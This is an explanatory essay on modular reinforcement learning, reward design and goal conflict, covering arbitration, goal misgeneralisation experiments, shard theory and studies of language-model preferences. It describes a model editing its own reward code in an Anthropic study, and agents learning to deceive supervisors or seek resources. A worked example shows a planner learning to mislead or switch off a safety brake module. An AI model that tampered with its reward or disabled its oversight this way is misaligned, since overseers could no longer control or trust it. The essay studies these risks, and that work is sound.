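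Arbi-Q always follows a single module, so it would miss the move straight on in the earlier example, which was second best for both modules. The arbitrator may also have to learn about all 15,625 situations, although it chooses between only two modules instead of four moves. Someone also has to write the arbitrator's reward. Even with separate rewards, the designer still has to decide how much food is worth relative to safety, and build that decision into either the scale of the modules' rewards or the arbitrator's reward.

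No arbitrator can have every property a designer might want. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 argument by Sooraj Bhat, Isbell and Michael Mateas, who treat modules as voters and apply Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If an agent has at least three actions, no arbitration rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
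- The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's values by a constant does not change the agent's choice.
- No module gets its way all the time.

Adding values fails the fourth condition. Simpkins and Isbell say that Arbi-Q relaxes the last one, if we count the arbitrator as a module.

### An agent with four needs

One summed reward could also describe the tasks covered so far. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether separate rewards help an agent that, like an animal, has several needs at once. The simulated agent has four internal levels, comparable to an animal's levels of water and sugar. Each level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The agent raises a level by standing where the matching resource is plentiful,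 and the four resources are concentrated in different parts of a grid.

The researchers compared an undivided agent with a modular one. The undivided agent was a DQN whose reward was the reduction in a combined measure of how far all four levels were from their targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for bringing one level closer to its target, and an arbitrator that added their action values. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total, and every module received the same information as the undivided agent. Any advantage therefore did not come from a larger network or from hiding irrelevant information from the modules.

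Learning agents usually start by making many random moves to discover actions they would not otherwise try. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The undivided agent did better with a longer period. Even with a period of one step, the modular agent did as well as or better than the best undivided agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. When the agent goes to find water, the food module learns about places that its own values would not have led the agent to visit.

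In a second test, halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the agents had never experienced. The agents could then control only the other three levels. These stayed close to their targets in the modular agent, but in the undivided agent they were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The second result may depend on how Dulberg and colleagues combined the needs. For the undivided agent, they raised each of the four deviations to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. Suppose one level is 1 unit from its target and the others are on target. Correcting it reduces this measure from 1 to 0 and gives a reward of 1. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units from its target, the same correction reduces the measure from √(15⁴ + 1) to √(15⁴) and gives a reward of about 0.002. Holding one level at 20 therefore almost removed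 the undivided agent's reward for correcting the others, while the modular agent's rewards for them stayed the same. If the undivided agent had received the sum of the modules' four rewards, the stuck level would have contributed 0 and left the rest unchanged. The experiment does not separate the benefit of modules from the harm done by this formula.

The modules used Q-learning, so attractors were a possible problem. Dulberg and colleagues set γ to 0.5 because this worked best for the undivided agent, and used the same value for the modular one. At 0.5, moving and waiting have equal value in the three-fruit example, and any higher γ below 1 makes the agent wait. The result may not carry over to tasks that need more foresight. Dulberg and colleagues recognise that coordinating modules is an open problem, and suggest replacing the sum with an arbitrator that learns how much weight to give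 each need.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better with change. They also kept their levels stable as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to better exploration and more efficient internal representations.

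It also suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". The simulations give a reason a modular brain could be useful, but they aren't evidence that human brains work this way. The simulated needs are also easy to separate, since each has its own level and target. A designer whose agent has to win a game or run a warehouse must first find a suitable way to divide the task.

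### Local rewards that serve a global one

If a designer already has a global reward, a module's local reward should not lead it away from what that reward measures. One way to ensure this is potential-based shaping, the form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The module receives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the global reward and Φ is the designer's score for each state.

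Potential-based shaping can fix the reward for holding a parcel, which a robot could collect in full by standing still. Let Φ be 0.5 when the robot is holding the parcel and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Picking up the parcel now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each step of standing still with it gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. If the robot stands still forever, these penalties, discounted back to the pickup step, add up to −0.45 and cancel the reward for picking up the parcel. Dropping the parcel gives −0.5, and delivering it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A robot that picks up a parcel and delivers it on the next step therefore has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

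A good choice of Φ makes learning much faster. In the original column of squares, where only the bottom square gives a reward, suppose Φ is the true value of each square. Moving down then always gives a total reward of 0, while moving up from square 2 brings an immediate penalty of 0.171, the size of the critic's error for that move. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because every mistake is penalized immediately. A designer who knew the true values would have little need for learning, so in practice Φ is a rough guess.

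Modules can have different versions of Φ and still have the same goal. In work by Anna Harutyunyan and others, several modules each learned from a differently shaped version of the same reward. Laroche and colleagues cite this work and note that the modules therefore all had the same goal.

But shaping does not solve the problem of the gripper that shares a reward with a bad route planner. The gripper still receives r, which is 0 whenever the planner gets the route wrong. If the designer sent the gripper only the added terms, its return would be −Φ of the starting state whatever it did, so a good grip would bring no higher return than a bad one.

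Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for groups of agents, deal with this problem more directly. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues, in *Learning in Complex Domains*, define an agent's difference reward as the actual global reward minus what the global reward would have been without that agent. In symbols,

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Suppose two workers can each go to site A, go to site B or stay at the depot. The global reward G is the number of sites with at least one worker.

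| Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Global reward | Difference reward, worker 1 | Difference reward, worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| A | B | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Depot | B | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Depot | Depot | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If each worker received 1 for being at a site, two workers at A would have no reason to separate. With difference rewards, either worker can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by moving to B, which also raises the global reward by 1. Any change in worker i's behaviour changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what worker i does.

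The global reward would also encourage a worker to move to B, but it gives 1 to a worker at the depot when the other worker covers a site. This problem is worse in large groups. If 100 workers choose among 100 sites at random, the number of covered sites varies with a standard deviation of about 3, while one worker's own choice changes it by at most 1. The worker's difference reward is 1 if it is alone at its site and 0 otherwise, which removes most of the noise from the other workers' choices.

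Difference rewards do not coordinate the workers. If both are at A and both respond by moving to B, they are together again and each still receives 0. The designer must also calculate what would have happened without each worker. This is easy when counting sites, but in most real tasks it requires a good model of the environment.

Difference rewards don't help the gripper either. When the route planner gets lost, the robot delivers nothing with or without the gripper, so the gripper's difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0. When the robot succeeds, the gripper's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1, because the robot would have delivered nothing without it. Both values equal the global reward, so difference rewards remove none of the noise when a task needs every part to work.

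Klinkhammer and colleagues study a similar problem with simulated rovers that score only when three of them observe a place at the same time. A rover that arrives alone gets no reward, the same as one that goes somewhere useless. The researchers therefore train separate policies on simple local rewards, such as reaching a place of interest or staying near other rovers, and have each rover switch between them. To choose a policy, they measure how well each local reward is aligned with the global one, meaning how often the two rewards rank two actions the same way. This alignment depends on the situation. In a simpler version that needs only two rovers, the reward for reaching a place of interest is aligned with the global reward only if another rover is already there.

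They report that these rovers learned to coordinate on tasks that rovers with a single reward could not learn. But the designer still needs a global reward and a simulator, because measuring alignment involves simulating many random situations and calculating the global reward in each.

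## Does a single reward signal give an agent a single goal?

Shaping and difference rewards keep a module's reward aligned with a global one, but the module can still learn to pursue something other than its reward. So can an agent with only one reward signal, which can also learn several goals from that signal that can conflict with each other.

### What reward does to an agent

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to maximise. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so that similar situations are more likely to trigger them again. Suppose a robot recognises a parcel, turns towards the drop-off, releases its grip and receives a reward. The reward strengthens the computations behind all three steps. It would strengthen a computation about reward only if the robot had one and that computation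 had contributed to the delivery.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't do both. A robot can collect a lot of reward in training without having this preference.

One argument that agents will try to maximise reward is that training selects agents that score well. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot receives a reward exactly when it delivers a parcel, training cannot favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants deliveries. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for how many descendants they had, yet most people do not try to maximise that number.

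Another argument relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. If the robot could get more reward by tampering with its reward counter, such an algorithm would eventually teach it to tamper. But these theorems assume that the agent tries every action many times in every state. A real robot would break long before doing that, and it may never try tampering. Turner also thinks that a robot that already values deliveries and can predict the effects of its actions would have a reason to leave the counter alone, since rewarding itself for tampering would train it to tamper instead of deliver.

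Turner limited his 2022 argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning through a world model. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about his argument, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Agents that plan are the hardest case for his argument, because many of them explicitly search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

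### Planning with a learned prediction of reward

Byrnes describes a planning agent that learns to predict how much reward each plan would bring and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. A separate process corrects these predictions by comparing them with the reward received. At any given moment, the planner maximises predicted reward, which is in effect the agent's own ranking of outcomes. The planner and the correcting process together maximise actual reward, so whether the agent pursues reward depends partly on whether we count the correcting process as part of the agent.

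If the delivery robot's owner moves the reward to the top square without telling the robot, it keeps planning deliveries to the bottom until the correcting process catches up. The robot may also learn that a certain memory register stores its reward. If its predictor has attached the value to delivered parcels, a plan to overwrite the register has a predicted reward of 0. If the predictor has attached the value to a high number in the register, overwriting it is the best plan available. Both predictors are equally accurate during ordinary deliveries, so the reward doesn't favor either one. Byrnes thinks that the brain's learning rule mainly credits whatever became active in the world model about half a second before the reward. A desire for the reward signal itself can form this way but doesn't have to, and he points out that some people are hedonists and others are not.

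Unlike the robot, language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, and it is one reason he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022.

Turner also distinguishes optimising reward from exploiting loopholes. A coding model might pass tests by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. It might do this because it values the reward, or because it has learned to make tests pass. Tampering with the reward itself would be more direct evidence that it values the reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks edited its own reward code in well under 1% of trials. This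 supports Turner's view for that model, but the models of 2026 are much more capable.

### Why a learned goal can match the reward and still be wrong

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, distinguishes the base objective, which the training process optimises, from a mesa-objective, an internal standard that the trained network may use to choose its actions. The paper calls a network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible actions and chooses those that do best by such a standard. Training favours networks that do well on the base objective, and a network can do well with any mesa-objective that leads to the same actions as the base objective during training. The learned prediction in Byrnes's planner plays a similar role to a mesa-objective, although the designers build that planner's search themselves.

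Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, try to predict which goals an advanced agent would learn. Their main heuristic is that, other things being equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. They give three reasons why a goal that conflicts with human preferences might do so:

- The reward may be wrong in a consistent way. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for seeming to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera. If human supervisors often reward claims that they wrongly believe, an agent might learn to be convincing instead of truthful.
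- The agent may fixate on the feedback mechanism, for example on the number that a supervisor records. This can happen even if the reward function is perfect, because changing the record brings a high reward under any reward function.
- Some feature of the environment may happen to accompany reward. Many tasks require money or other resources, so training on them might repeatedly strengthen a goal of acquiring resources.

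Training on a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations, but the correlation between resources and reward might survive because resources are useful in most tasks. Making the agent better at predicting the world doesn't necessarily help either. Ngo and colleagues consider a planner with one model that predicts what will happen and another that predicts reward. If the reward predictions are biased, improving the first model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

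They also say that one agent can learn several goals from the same training, some desirable and some not, and compare this to people with conflicting drives. The desirable goals might then keep the agent from acting on the undesirable ones. But suppose an agent has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can invent many ways to make money, some will probably count as honest by its standard but dishonest by ours, and it will tend to find these as it searches for profit.

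### The goal misgeneralisation experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play simple video games from the screen image, using an actor-critic method and a correct reward function. They then changed one feature of each game.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
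|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reward of 10 for reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reward for reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs |
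| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the two mazes, the unintended goal matched the reward perfectly in training. Training gave the agent in the maze with a line no way to tell whether its designers cared about colour or shape. In the environment with keys and chests, collecting keys never earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training and the agent needed them to open chests. In the test, half of the keys were useless, and collecting those delayed the reward. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

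These failures differ from incompetence, because the agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of the difference. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but its path fits the pursuit of some reward function better than an arbitrary rule. They tried this in a small grid world, where each square was a possible goal. The test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the probability was about 7%. In complex environments this calculation quickly becomes impractical, because there are too many possible goals.

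A simplified CoinRun agent shows how a correct reward can strengthen the wrong tendency. Suppose the agent has a coin detector, which gives a reading of 1 for a move towards the coin, and a direction detector, which gives 2 for a move to the right. It multiplies each reading by a learned weight, adds the results to score each move, and usually makes the move with the higher score. Each reward raises each weight in proportion to its detector's reading. In training the coin is always on the right, so the direction weight grows twice as fast, reaching 2 when the coin weight reaches 1. If the coin is then placed on the left, moving left scores 1 × 1 = 1 and moving right scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the agent usually goes right.

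This agent has also learned to approach coins, but more weakly. If its coin detector reads 5 when a coin is very close, the score for moving left becomes 5 and the agent goes back for the coin. One reward has produced two tendencies, and the situation determines which one the agent follows. The real CoinRun agent may have been similar. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it had probably kept some attraction to coins.

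More varied training reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably in the test. In the cheese maze, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right and varied the size of that region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic also learned different things, although both had trained on the same reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the highest to those just in front of the final wall. In a comparison of 950 images, a visible coin made no clear difference to its values. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor continued to the right through it all 114 times it got there. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, it would have stopped at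 the wall or turned back. The two parts were not competing, because the critic does not control the agent's moves, but the shared reward had clearly not given them the same goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training objective would help. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward over many environments. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is at the end of 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end misses the coin in the other level and averages 0.99. The best possible average is 1, so training that gets within 0.01 of it could leave the wrong goal in place. The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in an environment and the agent's reward. This agent's regret in the unusual level is 1, the largest possible, so training that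 minimises the largest expected regret would not end with this agent.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, agents trained with existing regret-based methods also misgeneralised less than agents trained on random environments, although the methods did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. These methods need environments that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and a designer who never thinks of moving the coin may not include any.

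### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022, first as an account of how people acquire values. A shard is a set of learned computations that were strengthened by rewards in similar circumstances and that become active when such circumstances recur. For example, tasting juice rewards a small child, who then becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in sight. As the child's world model improves, the same drive can lead to more elaborate plans, such as going to the kitchen to look for juice. The reward system also strengthens drives towards company, play and warmth, each in its own circumstances. When several shards are active at once, they all influence which plan the child chooses.

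According to shard theory, a single reward signal normally produces many drives. The theory also predicts that the order of experiences matters, because an agent's existing drives affect which situations it enters and therefore what it learns next.

The best-known evidence comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right part of the maze. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Turner and others placed the cheese elsewhere and found that the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, depending on the maze. They also found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing those numbers. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

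These interventions are good evidence that the network has a distinct mechanism for approaching cheese, and that this mechanism competes with a tendency to go to the corner. But they don't rule out a single-goal description. An agent that values both cheese and the corner, and assigns a penalty to each step, would also choose differently in different mazes. The robot with the summed reward for deliveries and charging works this way, without internal conflict. To favour shard theory over this description, researchers would have to show that the agent's trade-offs are inconsistent. For example, it might accept a ten-step detour for cheese in one maze but refuse a five-step one in another maze that differs only in some irrelevant respect.

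The definition of a shard is also loose. If an agent behaves differently in two situations, one can always say that different shards were active, so the theory needs to predict in advance which drives will form and what will activate them. The maze agent is a small network that reacts to the current image, whereas an agent that plans far ahead could notice that one of its drives regularly undoes the work of another, and might settle on a fixed trade-off between them. Shard theory's supporters can accept that this sometimes happens, since people also learn to reconcile their desires. The disagreement is about how far this reconciliation goes before the agent starts to act on its drives in ways that matter.

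### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Utility Engineering* whether the preferences of language models fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and required each model to choose the one it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

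To these answers they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or about 84%, of cases. A good fit means that one scale of utility explains most of the choices.

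The fit improved as the models got larger. One test was for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

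Some of the preferences, though coherent, were clearly not what the developers wanted. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

But a forced choice can make preferences look more complete than they are. A model that could not compare two outcomes would still have to pick one, and if its picks were evenly divided, the analysis would record indifference. Choices between descriptions are also weak evidence about what a model would pursue over a long task, and even in the open questions, up to 40% of the answers did not match the fitted utilities. The results also provide little evidence about the effects of reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and they suspect that the cause is the pre-training text the models share.

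Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the errors of language models instead of their preferences. They asked the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

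The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current models in the summer of 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In all the tests, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question had markedly higher incoherence but were about as accurate as the others.

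Model size had mixed effects. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, errors became less incoherent on easy questions but stayed equally incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

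They infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The AI safety writer RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1, and could count as less coherent than one that gives the same wrong answer to everything. RobertM also notes that the small networks in the last experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing another objective.

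In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

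Two critiques address the long-task result. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem justified than a short one can. If this is a property of the questions, any model's answers would vary more after long reasoning. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

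The same behaviour can produce the results of both *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI*, which appear to disagree. Suppose a model chooses the correct one of two options 70% of the time. The first paper's method would average over the variation between answers and record a preference for that option. If the model's other choices were similar, they could all fit one ranking. The second paper measures how much of the error comes from that variation. On a squared-error version of its measure, the average error is 0.3, of which bias contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and variance contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so 70% of the error is incoherent.

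Neither method tests directly for conflicting goals. A model with two strong drives might trade them off consistently and so show few cycles and little variance, while a model with one goal might pursue it erratically. A commenter on RobertM's post suggests a more relevant sense of coherence, how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. A company, for example, can become more capable as it grows while its departments waste more effort working against each other. Measuring this in a language model would require identifying its parts and what each one steers towards, as researchers have begun to do for the maze agent.

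### Conflict without separate signals

An agent with a single reward signal can still have conflicting goals. Byrnes expects such conflict because no agent understands a complicated world completely. The agent learns many partial patterns about what is good, each from limited experience, and in a new situation these patterns can point to different actions. The CoinRun and maze agents are simple examples, each trained with one correct reward function.

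With a single signal, however, further training can resolve such a conflict. Suppose the simplified CoinRun agent's learning rule also lowers each weight, again in proportion to the detector's reading, after a move that brings less reward than expected. If the coin is now as often on the left as on the right, every move to the right that misses a coin on the left lowers the direction weight and leaves the coin weight unchanged. Once the direction weight is less than half the coin weight, the agent usually heads for the coin on either side. Separate signals can preserve both tendencies, because each module is still rewarded for its own. But a single signal can resolve only the conflicts that arise during training, and an agent may first face a conflict between its goals after training has ended.

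## How do separate reward signals produce conflicting goals, and can such an agent stay stable?

When modules with separate rewards prefer different actions, an arbitrator can pick one, but the conflict is harder to manage if one module can affect what another observes or does. A module that learns only from its own reward treats the other modules as part of its environment, and it can learn to get around them as it would any other obstacle.

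### How a planner learns to defeat a safety module

Suppose the delivery robot has a planner that receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, and a brake module that receives −10 if the robot falls over an edge and 0 otherwise. The brake module can make the robot turn back. Turning back never lowers the module's reward, so the module learns to turn the robot back at most drops it sees through the camera, including those beside a safe bridge.

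Crossing the bridge takes three moves, so with γ = 0.9 a delivery by that route is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the planner. The long route takes seven moves, so a delivery that way is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If the brake module turns the robot back at the bridge, the robot loses two moves before it starts the long route, and the delivery is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43.

| What the planner does | Chance of being turned back | Planner's expected return |
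|---|---|---|
| Drives onto the bridge as usual | 80% | 0.51 |
| Takes the long route | None | 0.53 |
| Spends one move tilting the camera upwards, then crosses | 10% | 0.69 |
| Spends two moves switching off the brake module, then crosses | None | 0.66 |

At first the planner learns to avoid the bridge, because avoiding it returns 0.53 and crossing it returns 0.51. If the planner then happens to tilt the camera before a crossing, the higher return reinforces the tilt, and the planner learns to mislead the brake module. If someone bolts the camera in place, switching off the brake module becomes the best option. The planner can learn this by ordinary trial and error, without a concept of deception or even a representation of the brake module. A planner with a good world model might find the strategy without trying it first.

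Misleading the brake module does no harm if the bridge is safe, but suppose one crossing in ten ends in a fall on the second move. Tilting the camera is still worth 0.63 to the planner, because it loses the delivery reward when the robot falls but never receives the −10 penalty for the fall. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards would value crossing at 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = −0.17, so it would take the long route without needing a brake.

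The brake module can also learn. After a few falls, it might start turning back whenever the camera points upwards, and the planner would then gain from finding a different trick. On a safe bridge there are no falls, so the brake module never receives an error from which it could learn about the camera.

For this conflict to arise, the two modules must have different rewards, the planner must be able to influence the brake module, and the planner's reward must leave out most of the harm that the brake module prevents. If the planner could not move the camera or reach the switch, the modules would still disagree about the bridge, but neither could undermine the other.

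### Footbridges and frozen credit cards

Byrnes describes a human version of this conflict in *Reward Is Not Enough*. He knows a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it were dangerous, so he turns around and misses the rest of the walk. He says brains contain subsystems that don't share our goals and that we can't directly control. Someone in his position might take another path next time, as the robot's planner does, or look straight ahead while crossing, which resembles tilting the camera.

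In Byrnes's account, the brainstem doesn't learn, so the footbridge example is a conflict between a person's learned goals and an innate circuit, not between two modules that learned from different rewards.

A reader of the post mentioned people who freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice so they can't spend money. This resembles switching off the brake module, because a person who is thinking ahead blocks an impulse that would otherwise win later. The ice works if the urge passes before the card thaws. But this behaviour doesn't require two reward signals either, because a person with a single reward signal who gives too much weight to immediate pleasure would have the same reason to freeze the card during a calm moment.

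### When a reward for a means creates an end

Modules with separate rewards are often rewarded for a useful step rather than for the final result. The gripper, for example, is rewarded for holding a parcel, and it could learn to value holding parcels for its own sake rather than as a means to that result.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible behaviour. They study a single agent with one reward function, but the same mathematics applies to a module with its own reward. Their example has three states:

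- The common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and then reaches the means.
- The means gives a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, so its average is about 0.97. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1, the lowest average possible.

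The means has a low reward but a high value, because it is one step from the goal. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward function that mixes up the two:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the share that comes from value. The table uses β = 0.05 and measures value relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
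| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

With the mixed reward, staying at the means brings 3.9 per step, while repeatedly going to the goal brings an average of 1.02. The agent therefore stays at the means, even though the mixed reward for the goal is about 25 times as large. With these numbers, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, the agent will stay there if M is large enough and ε small enough.

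They identify two properties of an environment that make this mistake dangerous. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can reach that goal only once, but it can stay at the top of the ladder for any length of time. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, agents learned a reward function from human feedback. The function rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

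Marklund and colleagues explain why a reward function learned from people's choices might contain this mistake. Someone comparing two short clips of the game may prefer the one that ends at the top of the ladder because they expect the agent to get the key next. A common learning method treats this choice as evidence that the top rung is rewarding in itself. In their model, if people compare single steps from the same state and the method has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

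A charging module can turn a means into an end without any such mistake. If it receives a reward for every step at the charger, it gains nothing by leaving, because its reward does not depend on deliveries. An agent trained on the sum of charging and delivery rewards could also learn to stay there if the charging reward were too large, but lost deliveries would lower its total. With separate rewards, only the arbitrator can take the lost deliveries into account. A better charging reward would depend on how much charge the battery gained, so the module would receive no more reward once the battery was full.

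Some innate drives may also have begun as means to an end and come to be pursued for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists often explain desires for food and play this way.

### Tuning the balance between modules

The reader who mentioned the frozen credit cards doubted that AI designers could tune drives as safely as evolution has. Designers might face a rapidly changing environment, uncertainty about the modules' relative capabilities, and a system that could modify itself. The reader took the frozen cards as a sign of what happens when a brain's environment changes moderately, and expected changes to the architecture to cause much worse failures.

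Whether the robot's planner tilts the camera depends on the modules' relative abilities. Suppose the designers improve the brake module until it turns the robot back on 60% of crossings with a tilted camera. Tilting is now worth 0.52, slightly less than the long route, so the planner stops doing it. If a later version of the planner learns a better angle and lowers this figure to 50%, tilting is worth 0.56 and the planner starts again. A small improvement in one module can therefore make a stable agent unstable, even if the designers change neither reward.

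Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*, part of their *Embedded Agency* series, discuss how to keep the parts of an agent from working against each other. They want designs to have "robustness to relative scale", meaning that the designs don't depend on their subsystems being similarly powerful. A generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data, lacks this property. If one network becomes much better than the other, training can fail because there is no longer a useful signal to learn from.

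Byrnes gave the reader two replies. The first was that developers will have to deal with conflicting goals, because nobody knows how to build a safe AGI without them. Conflicts can arise even under one reward signal, and the boundary between an AGI and other systems is partly arbitrary. If we count training updates and human feedback as parts of the AGI, it already contains parts that change it without sharing its current goals.

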